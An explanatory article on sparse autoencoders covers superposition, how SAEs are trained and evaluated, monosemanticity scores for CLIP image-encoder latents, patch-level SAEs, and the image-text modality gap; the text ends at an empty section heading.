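# Sparse autoencoder features beyond text concepts: vision-language models and temporal difference learning in language models

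## How a sparse autoencoder finds features, and how a claim about one is tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. People can often give a direction a name, such as "bridge", "legal citation" or "code error", after looking at the inputs on which it appears. The method became known in 2023 and 2024 for the concepts it found in language models. Researchers have since applied it to image encoders, models that handle images and text together, models that control robots, and language models that learn from rewards or examples in a prompt. How well it works on these models depends partly on what counts as evidence that it has found a feature.

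### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network takes in its input as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer turns one vector into another. The numbers the network computes internally for a given input are called activations. A transformer, the design behind most current language models and many image models, first splits its input into tokens, which are word fragments in text and small patches in an image. It maintains a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each block of the transformer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it.

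Reading such a vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, whereas one that responded to a single concept would be monosemantic. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to represent a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that multiplying the vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, changes what every coordinate means without changing what the network computes.

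Elhage and colleagues treat features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents, as directions in the space of activations. An activation is then a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight gives the strength of one feature. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. If each feature is absent from most inputs, this interference is rare and does little harm. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to fit five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks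 kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

An even smaller case shows why recovering such features takes a nonlinear method. Suppose two features each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference. A method that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that this method recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when *p* is 0.01. The best linear method recovers half, however rare the features are.

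Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, make both neurons polysemantic without overlapping. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. Their explanation is that training to predict text favors ambiguous neurons. With four equally likely cases and one on-off neuron, the prediction loss is lower if the neuron fires for two of the cases (about 0.7) than if it fires for one (about 0.8). A polysemantic neuron is therefore a reason to look for better directions, but it doesn't show how many there are.

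### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE looks for those directions using activations alone. Researchers run the studied model over a large dataset, save the activation vectors from one place in the model (Bricken and colleagues saved 8 billion), and train the SAE to reproduce each vector after passing it through a wide middle layer. The units of that layer are called latents. The SAE processes an activation *x* in three steps.

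The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent. A non-linearity, in the basic design the ReLU function, replaces every negative number with zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that remain, each scaled by its latent's value. The full set of directions *d* is the dictionary:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

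Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, which is λ times the total activity of the latents. If the length of the directions were not controlled, training could reduce this penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every *z* and stretching every *d*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing each direction at length 1.

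A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose the dictionary has three directions of length 1, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Twice the third direction reconstructs the activation exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2. Adding 1.2 times the first direction to 1.6 times the second also reconstructs it exactly, but with a penalty of 2.8, so training favours using the third latent alone. The encoder has to find this solution in one pass, without trying the alternatives. It can do this because its weights can differ from the decoder's directions. For example, if the first latent has encoder weights (1, −0.75), its value is 1 on the activation (1, 0) and 0 on (1.2, 1.6).

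The same dictionary can also mislead. Suppose the network adds the first two features at strength 1 each, which makes (1, 1). The penalty on this true combination is 2. A quarter of the first direction plus 1.25 times the third also makes (1, 1), with a penalty of only 1.5. If the training data had made the third direction worth learning, the penalty would favour this second description, even though it contains a feature that the network never wrote. Sparsity is an assumption about how networks store things, and a description with a low penalty need not match the network's own. Shi and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a decoder can read a feature's value back from the claim that someone has recovered the feature's actual direction, which can be false even when the first is true.

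Stronger algorithms than the SAE exist for the same problem. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the studied network could not access itself, since its own layers are no more powerful than an SAE.

The L1 penalty grows with the strength of the active latents as well as their number, so it pushes each one below its proper value. With λ at 0.2, the best setting for the third latent in the first example is 1.9, where 2 would be exact. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the *K* largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. Its weakness is that *K* is the same for every input. With *K* at 1, the activation (1, 1) is reconstructed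 as 1.4 times the third direction, or (0.84, 1.12), which is close but merges two features into one. BatchTopK keeps the *K* × *B* largest values across a batch of *B* inputs, so a crowded photograph can use more latents than a plain one.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction loss instead. They divide the latents into nested groups, from a small first group up to the whole dictionary, and train each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. This pushes the early latents to capture broad structure and leaves detail to the later ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of image encoders, uses groups that hold roughly the first 6%, 19%, 44% and 100% of the latents. Because only the reconstruction loss changes, the scheme works with either ReLU or BatchTopK.

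Three numbers describe a trained autoencoder. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the activation; Bricken and colleagues used factors from 1 to 256. L0 is the number of nonzero latents on a given input, usually averaged over many inputs. R² measures reconstruction and equals 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so a perfect copy scores 1 and always outputting the average activation scores 0. Allowing more latents per input generally raises R² but makes each description longer, so L0 and R² mean little without each other.

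In the two-feature example above, R² scored the features themselves. Here it can score only the rebuilt activation, because nobody knows the true features of a trained network. In the two-dimensional example, a quarter of the first direction plus 1.25 times the third reproduces the activation (1, 1) perfectly, but it misstates the strength of the first feature and omits the second. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE had worked, found none that satisfied them, and relied instead on several measurements and on inspecting latents by hand.

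### The first results, on text

The method went from very small language models to a commercial one in under a year. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found the latents easier to describe than the model's own coordinates, random directions or the output of standard statistical decompositions, although this advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token,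 and the SAEs' copies of the activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance. The researchers found latents for landmarks, famous people and sarcasm. Many responded to the same concept in different languages, and some responded to pictures although the SAEs had trained only on text. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### What counts as evidence

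Training does not label the latents. To name one, researchers usually start by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Careful researchers then test the latent on inputs made for the purpose. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelt variable in a Python program. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on a misspelling in ordinary English, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they broadened the description to "errors in code".

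Language models can do part of this work at scale. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a model writes a description of a latent from sample texts, then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries, an arbitrary selection rather than the clearest examples, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

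Top-activating inputs can show that a latent is specific, at least when it is strongly active, but they are a poor guide to its weaker activity. Text in Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent was strongly active and 25% of those on which it was barely active. Top-activating inputs also cannot show sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. The Arabic latent was not active on the common prefix "al-", where a different latent was active instead. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure for abstract concepts, because measuring it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. A more basic worry comes from work cited by Shi and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.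 This is why comparisons with untrained networks matter.

Correlating a latent with a known variable is a stricter test, where such a variable exists. Bricken and colleagues built a numerical score for how likely a piece of text was to be in Arabic script, compared it with their latent over 40 million tokens, and found a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is lower if the latent is active without the script or inactive when the script is present, and a reader can check it without relying on anyone's judgment of what the latent represents. But if two variables rise and fall together in the data, a latent that tracks one will correlate with the other. Searching many latents can also turn up a high correlation by chance. Among 4,096 latents that have nothing to do with a variable, the best correlation over 100 independent observations will typically be a little under 0.4. This effect is negligible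 with 40 million tokens, but not in an experiment with a few hundred trials, unless the researchers test the chosen latent again on fresh data.

Neither method shows that the network uses what the latent tracks. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns from activations, so its latents could reflect structure in the data that the network does not use. Interventions address this problem, and they provide independent evidence because the SAE was not trained on the network's output.

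Ablation sets a latent to zero and lets the model continue running. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was for the letter "s", as expected if the model used the latent to continue words like "let's". Ablating the Arabic latent made the one-layer model worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting a full stop. A related technique copies values from one run into another. Cunningham and colleagues took sentences in which the model has to work out who received something, changed one name, and copied latent values from the altered sentence into the original. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to bring the predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence.

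If ablating a latent clearly changes the output, that is good evidence that something along its direction matters to the output. It is weaker evidence that the latent's label is correct, because directions overlap. In the two-dimensional dictionary, for example, removing some of (0.6, 0.8) also removes some of both other directions. A lack of effect is even harder to interpret, because another latent may carry the same information, as the several Arabic latents do.

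Steering sets a latent to a chosen value, often a very high one. Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In a more precise test, they raised a latent for addition while the model read a program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model gave the answer 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. The researchers had based their descriptions on texts where the latents were active and intervened in texts where they were not, so the successful predictions are good evidence for the descriptions. However, they only show what the model does when a latent is forced to a value that may be far outside its normal range. As a further check, the researchers estimated the influence of latents when the model worked through code that did add, and the addition latent ranked among the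 top ten.

Shi and colleagues propose a scale with six levels of claim, and a successful intervention of this kind supports a claim at the fifth level. The sixth is much harder to support, since it requires a feature-based account that predicts what the model will do in situations the account was not based on.

How to interpret any of these tests depends on how researchers found the latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish concepts that researchers specify before an analysis from concepts that the analysis discovers. They review two large evaluations of the first kind. In one, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better across 113 classification tasks than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. In the other, asking the model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. Peng and colleagues accept these results and argue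 that SAEs are most useful when nobody can specify the concept beforehand.

Much of the early evidence falls between the two. The Arabic latent emerged from training without labels, but Bricken and colleagues chose to present it because script is easy to score, and they describe such examples as cherry-picked. One excellent latent shows that the method can produce such latents, but finding out what it usually produces requires a sample. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents considerably easier to interpret on average. In work on image encoders, researchers can give every latent a monosemanticity score, which measures how alike its activating images are, without choosing a concept in advance. Researchers looking for temporal difference errors (the gap between the reward a learner expected and what it got) in the language model Llama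 3 70B instead started with a variable from an existing theory and looked for the latents that matched it best. Because they selected latents this way, a high correlation is partly a product of the search, and the case for the latents depends much more on how the model's behaviour changes when someone alters them.

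## Single-concept features in CLIP's image encoder

### How CLIP learns and what it outputs

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks trained on images and captions from the web. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training compares every image in a batch with every caption in the batch. It then adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs end up close together and other pairs further apart, as the LessWrong post *Part 1 Enhancing Inner Alignment in CLIP Vision Transformers* explains.

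CLIP is trained without a list of categories. To classify images with it, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a hen", and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

ViT-L/14-336px, one of CLIP's image encoders, is a transformer that divides a 336×336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14×14 pixels. It also has a class token, which belongs to no part of the image and collects information from the patches as the transformer's blocks run. A final matrix, the projection layer, turns the class token's 1,024 numbers into the 768 that make up the encoder's output. Those 768 numbers have to represent whatever a caption might mention, including objects, settings, styles and printed words. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an encoder like this should store many overlapping features.

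Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained SAEs on this encoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They ran the encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and saved the class token's vector after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and after the projection layer. At each of these five points they trained BatchTopK SAEs, with and without Matryoshka groups, at expansion factors from 1 to 64. *K* was 20, so an image used about 20 latents. Each SAE processed about 410 million vectors, or roughly 320 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training images. They did not use the class labels to train the SAEs.

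### Scoring how alike a latent's images are

An SAE with tens of thousands of latents has too many for anyone to inspect by hand. Pach and colleagues therefore defined the monosemanticity score, based on how alike a latent's activating images are. A separate vision model, DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the similarity *s* of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The latent's activations are rescaled so that the lowest over all images is 0 and the highest is 1. Each pair of images then gets a weight, the product of its two rescaled activations *a*, so a pair counts only if the latent is active on both images. The score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs:

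MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

For example, suppose two images of parrots and two of rulers have a similarity of 0.8 within each kind and 0.1 between kinds. A latent with activations (1, 0.9, 0, 0) is active only on the parrots, so only the parrot pair has nonzero weight, and the score is that pair's similarity, 0.80. A latent with activations (1, 0.5, 0.8, 0) is also active on one ruler, so three pairs have nonzero weight. They contribute 0.4, 0.08 and 0.04, and dividing the sum of 0.52 by the total weight of 1.7 gives a score of 0.31.

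The formula in an earlier preprint of the paper by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. In the example, this barely separates the parrot latent (0.12) from the mixed one (0.09). On a realistic image set, the formula would be useless. A latent fully active on 50 parrots out of 50,000 images would score less than a millionth, because almost every pair has zero weight. Yet both versions of the paper report the same scores for CLIP, some as high as 1.00. Dividing by the number of pairs could give such a score only if nearly every image activated the latent fully and looked the same. The reported scores therefore almost certainly come from the weighted average, the formula in the published NeurIPS version.

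Comparing 50,000 images pair by pair takes about 1.25 billion comparisons. *MonoLoss* (2026) derives a way to compute the same score in a single pass over the images, and reports speedups of up to 1,200 times in evaluation. A short identity shows why a single pass is enough. If *u* is an image's DINOv2 vector scaled to length 1, then

2 Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ = ‖Σ aₙuₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²

where the sum on the left runs over pairs and the sums on the right run over single images. A program can add up the weighted vectors as it goes and never has to compare two images directly.

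### How the latents scored

None of CLIP's own neurons scored above about 0.01. The best SAE latent at the same width (an expansion factor of 1) scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. The best latent in the Matryoshka SAEs scored higher at all five places, but their R² was about two to three points lower. After the projection layer, about 90% of the Matryoshka latents scored higher than the original neurons.

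The best latent is a poor guide to the typical one. Pach and colleagues also give averages, which at equal width range from 0.03 at layer 11 to 0.17 at layers 22 and 23. The effect of width is easiest to see after the projection layer, where the results for the Matryoshka SAEs were:

| Expansion factor | Latents | Best score | Average score | R² | Images per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% | 1,300 |
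| 2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 71.6% | 650 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% | 320 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 76.0% | 160 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% | 80 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% | 23 |

The last column is calculated from the others. It gives the average number of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on which a latent is active, when each image activates about 20 latents.

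The average score rises until the expansion factor reaches 4, then falls, ending below where it started. The number of latents above any given score still keeps growing, because the SAEs get wider faster than the proportion of such latents shrinks. A wide SAE may therefore be better for finding a latent for a particular concept, though a randomly chosen latent is likely to be clearer at an expansion factor of 4.

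The perfect score of 1.00 at a factor of 64 requires only a latent that is active on just two near-duplicate images, because its score is then the similarity of those two images. With 49,152 latents, a few such cases would be unsurprising. The lowest scores also fall as the SAEs get wider, to −0.12 at a factor of 64, as one would expect if some latents were active on just a few unrelated images.

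Image encoders other than CLIP's can also have high-scoring latents. Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on three of them, and the best latents at equal width scored 0.83 for SigLIP, 0.79 for WebSSL and 0.59 for AIMv2. WebSSL learned from images without any text, so a model does not need captions to have latents like these.

The latents also seem to differ from one another. For 12,278 latents in one SAE, Pach and colleagues compared the sets of 16 images that activated each latent most. Of about 75 million pairs, 16,000 shared at least one image, and only 20 had a large overlap, so few latents can be exact copies of each other. The result is weaker evidence that the latents represent different concepts, because with more than a million images in the dataset, two parrot latents could easily have different parrots in their top 16.

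### Whether people agree with the score

A high score means that DINOv2 places the images close together, which is useful only if people also see them as alike. To test whether they do, Pach and colleagues asked 71 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of image grids. Each grid held the 16 images that most activated one neuron or latent, and workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority answer counted.

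In the NeurIPS version of the paper by Pach and colleagues, the majority chose the grid with the higher score in 82.8% of questions. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The main text of the preprint gave lower figures of 79.0% overall, 55.7% for the smallest differences and 93.5% for the largest, although a table in its appendix showed 100% for the largest.

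The overall figure depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They included similar numbers of small, medium and large score differences, whereas two latents picked at random from one SAE often have similar scores. On the 126 questions with the smallest differences, the result was consistent with guessing. The score can therefore separate clear latents from confused ones, but it is poor at ranking latents with similar scores. The workers also saw only the 16 images that activated each latent most strongly, so their answers do not show whether a latent represents the same concept when it is weakly active.

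### Whether the score rewards sparsity

The average latent's score fell from 0.37 at *K* = 1 to 0.19 at 10, 0.16 at 20 and 0.07 at 50, while R² rose from 31.3% to 60.6%, 66.8% and 74.9%. (The caption gives an expansion factor of 16 for these results, but the figures at *K* = 20 match those for a factor of 1.) Pach and colleagues conclude that stricter sparsity gives more monosemantic latents, and they chose *K* = 20 as a compromise between monosemanticity and reconstruction. A smaller *K* could also raise the score simply because latents are active on fewer images.

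This is a serious problem for the comparison with CLIP's own neurons. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on 50 images of parrots and about 0.5 on nearly all of the other 49,950 images. Pairs of parrot images get only about four millionths of the total weight, so the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of any two images. A latent that is 1 on the same 50 images and 0 on all the others has the same top images as the neuron, but it scores 0.80 if that is the average similarity between the parrot images.

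The scores of CLIP's neurons average 0.0135 at every layer and hardly differ between neurons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. The simplest explanation is that 0.0135 is the average similarity of two ImageNet images according to DINOv2, and that the neurons are active on too many images to score anything else. The contrast between 0.01 for neurons and 0.86 for latents therefore shows mainly that neurons are dense and latents are sparse. Pach and colleagues give more direct evidence that neurons are polysemantic by showing one whose top images mix cellphones and rulers, but this is a single example. A fairer comparison would set each neuron's weaker activations to zero before computing the score.

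Sparsity explains much less of the difference in scores between SAEs. Being active on few images makes a high score possible, but only if those images are alike. A latent active on 20 images chosen at random would score about 0.01 on average, the same as a neuron. At equal width, the plain BatchTopK SAEs use about 20 latents per image at both layer 11 and layer 23, but their latents score 0.03 on average at layer 11 and 0.15 at layer 23. In the table above, the average latent at a factor of 64 is active on about one-fourteenth as many images as at a factor of 4, but has a lower score.

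The score favors narrow concepts over broad ones. ImageNet has more than 100 classes of dog, so a latent that was active on every dog and nothing else would cover thousands of images, many of them not very similar. It would score lower than a latent for koalas, although both respond to a single concept. Pach and colleagues found a similar pattern with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with group sizes that matched the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. Latents in the first and smallest group had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for those in the last. The later latents also tended to respond to narrower taxonomic groups, though not in perfect order. Part of the benefit of a low *K* may therefore be that each latent has to cover less.

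In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained on labels, with *K* at 32, 64 and 128. For CLIP on ImageNet, the average monosemanticity score fell from 0.498 to 0.464 and then 0.424 as *K* rose. They also used labels instead of image similarity to measure class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that come from its most common class. For CLIP, this fell from 0.220 to 0.150 and then 0.103.

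However, purity has the same bias toward narrow concepts. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. With *K* at 32, the average latent is active on about 195 of the 50,000 images, so a latent with average activity cannot have a purity above 0.26. With *K* at 128, the average is about 780 images and the limit is 0.06. Measured purity can be higher because some latents are active on far fewer images than average. Even so, raising *K* was almost certain to lower purity, whatever the latents had learned.

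A comparison at a fixed *K* avoids most of this problem. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on latents that were active before the TopK selection but were not selected. This leaves the number of active latents per image unchanged, so the average latent is active on as many images as before. With *K* at 32 on CLIP, the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.498 to 0.526 and purity from 0.220 to 0.278, while R² stayed almost the same (0.775 and 0.774). The supervised transformer gained more, from 0.346 to 0.474 in monosemanticity score and from 0.244 to 0.384 in purity. Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximized the monosemanticity score, which partly explains why that score rose. Purity also rose, although they did not tune the penalty for it, and this is good evidence that the score measures something real about the latents.

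### What depends on DINOv2

Scoring with DINOv2 is more informative than scoring with CLIP, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels. With CLIP, a latent could score well just because CLIP places its images close together. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B, the original neurons averaged 0.48 and the latents at equal width averaged 0.52 to 0.61. A score of 0.5 is thus excellent with DINOv2 but close to the baseline with CLIP, so scores mean little without the baseline for the same similarity model. The two models still rank latents in much the same way, and the Mechanical Turk workers agreed about equally well with both.

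Both models compare whole images, so latents for some kinds of concept can score low even when they respond to a single concept. A latent for polka dots could be active on a dress, a mug and an umbrella, and a model that represents mainly objects would give these images low similarity scores. This may partly explain the low scores at layer 11. Early layers of vision models often represent textures and simple shapes, and a latent for one texture could be active on images that have only that texture in common.

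The choice of similarity model matters even more if the score becomes a training objective. *MonoLoss* adds the score to the SAE's loss, which makes each training epoch only about 4% slower. The SAE then learns latents that activate on images the similarity model rates as similar, so a high score is no longer independent evidence that the latents are monosemantic. That evidence would have to come from human judgments or class labels.

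### Where in an image a latent is active

An SAE trained on the class token can suggest that an image contains a parrot, but not where the parrot is. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on every token position instead. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 latents and uses the basic ReLU design with an L1 penalty. It reads the residual stream after layer 11 of a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches.

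Each latent has an activation at every patch, and these activations form a rough map of the image. One latent was active on the hen in two images of different styles. Others, such as one for yellow and one for a net, were active in only one of the images. To summarize a whole image, Lim and colleagues count the patches on which a latent is active. The latents they found include one for the printed word "MILK". Some of the latents remained consistent on datasets that PatchSAE was not trained on.

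For each latent they also calculated label entropy, which measures how widely its activity is spread over ImageNet's classes. If *p* is a class's share of the latent's total activity on its top images, the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. It is 0 when all the activity comes from one class and about 0.69 when two classes share it equally. Latents with low entropy tended to represent a particular class. Some latents with high entropy responded to a visual style found in many classes, while others had no identifiable meaning. Most of the latter were active rarely and weakly, so the researchers needed all three measurements to tell the two kinds apart. This is another reason why a wide spread of images doesn't prove that a latent is polysemantic.

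A map shows the position at which CLIP holds information, which may not be the part of the image the information came from. By layer 11, the transformer's attention layers have mixed information from other patches into each patch's vector. Covering a patch and running the encoder again would test more directly where the information came from.

Lim and colleagues tested whether CLIP uses the latents. They replaced the activations at layer 11 with PatchSAE's reconstruction, removed some of the latents, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations, 64.82% with the full reconstruction, and 0.1%, or chance level, with no latents. The researchers then found the latents that were active most often on the training images of each class. Removing these lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random latents, or of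 latents common across the whole dataset, had little effect until many were removed. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on which latents are removed, not just how many. This doesn't show that each latent's name is right, because the researchers selected latents by class and not by what they appeared to represent.

### What changes when CLIP is adapted

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new classification task from a few examples per class. MaPLe keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds trainable tokens to both the image and the text encoder. Adaptation could improve accuracy by making the image encoder detect properties it had missed, or by connecting properties it already detected to the right class names.

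They tested this on 11 datasets. For each, MaPLe trained on half of the classes, and the researchers compared the latents that were most active on each class before and after. Four of the datasets show the range of results, with latent counts averaged over the trained classes:

| Dataset | Latents active before and after | Newly active latents | Accuracy on trained classes | Accuracy on other classes |
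|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 10.8 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 69.3% → 68.4% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 10.9 | 0.07 | 66.6% → 81.1% | 68.8% → 71.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1% → 75.2% | 53.4% → 55.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 42.6% → 73.1% | 62.4% → 55.8% |

On Flowers102, accuracy on the trained classes rose by almost 32 points while the most active latents barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from new connections between existing features and classes. EuroSAT is the clear exception, with about four new latents per class. Its satellite images are also among the least similar to the ImageNet photographs PatchSAE was trained on.

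The results for classes that MaPLe was not trained on support the same conclusion. Accuracy fell slightly for the flower species left out of training, although it should have risen for every species if adaptation had made the image encoder better at recognizing flowers in general. Accuracy on the untrained classes fell in four of the 11 datasets, and in ten it changed less favorably than accuracy on the trained classes.

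PatchSAE could also have missed some changes. It learned its dictionary from CLIP before adaptation, so a feature that MaPLe introduced might have no latent and would be lost in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues checked this by repeating the latent-removal test with an SAE trained on the adapted model, and judged that the original SAE transferred well. The image latents also cannot show what MaPLe does to the text encoder, which produces the class-name vectors. If those vectors moved toward features that the image encoder already had, accuracy would rise with no change in the image latents.

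## Whether the same feature serves images and text

Counting the latents that are active on both images and text is not enough to show how much a model's representations of the two overlap. A latent that is active on both photographs of parrots and sentences about parrots suggests that the model represents parrots the same way for both, but the SAE could also have combined two unrelated representations into one latent. An SAE can also split one shared representation into a latent for photographs and another for text.

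### Text latents that responded to pictures

Templeton and colleagues found an early and well-known example with SAEs trained on text. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was also active on photographs of the bridge. Some matches were more abstract, such as a latent for backdoors in computer code that was also active on pictures of hidden cameras.

The SAEs had never processed an image, so their training could not have linked an image direction to a text direction. The photographs must have produced activations that already contained something the text-trained encoder could detect. Chance overlap between directions is unlikely to explain such a specific match.

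Templeton and colleagues gave examples but did not report what share of latents responded to matching pictures, how often the bridge latent missed a photograph of the bridge, or how much of an image's activation the dictionary could reconstruct. A large part of that activation might have no counterpart in text. They steered a text conversation with the bridge latent, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude used the latent to describe pictures.

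### The modality gap

CLIP's training pulls each image's vector toward its caption's, but image and caption vectors still occupy different regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in CLIP and SigLIP in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They found that the vectors of two images, or of two captions, were more similar on average than those of an image and a caption.

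An exaggerated example with three numbers per vector shows how CLIP can work despite the gap. The first number stands for parrots, the second for rulers, and the third is positive for photographs and negative for captions:

- photograph of a parrot: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- caption about a parrot: (0.6, 0, −0.8)
- caption about a ruler: (0, 0.6, −0.8)

The two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.64 although they describe different things. The photograph's similarity is −0.28 to the parrot caption and −0.64 to the ruler caption, so CLIP would still choose the right one. The gap lowers both of the photograph's similarities by 0.64, which leaves their order unchanged. CLIP's training only compares images with captions, so it doesn't penalize a constant offset of this kind.

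The gap does make it harder to describe images with text vectors. In the example, no sum of caption vectors with positive weights can equal the photograph's vector, because the third number of the sum is always negative. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a method that explains an image as a mixture of named text concepts. The method rotates the text vectors and is trained to preserve the similarities between images rather than to reproduce each image vector exactly.

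The gap between image and text vectors can lead an SAE trained on both to split shared features. A single latent with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) can reproduce the parrot photograph. Reproducing it with a latent for parrots in general, (1, 0, 0), also requires a latent for photographs in general, (0, 0, 1). Sparsity favors the single latent, and the caption then gets a separate one. The dictionary ends up with two parrot latents even though the model has a single parrot direction.

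The reconstruction loss discourages an SAE from merging separate image and text directions into one latent. If a model stored parrot photographs along (1, 0) and parrot captions along (0, 1), a joint latent pointing halfway between them could at best reconstruct either one as (0.5, 0.5), which misses half of its squared length. An SAE with enough latents would reconstruct both more accurately by giving each its own.

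### Latents for one modality in a shared space

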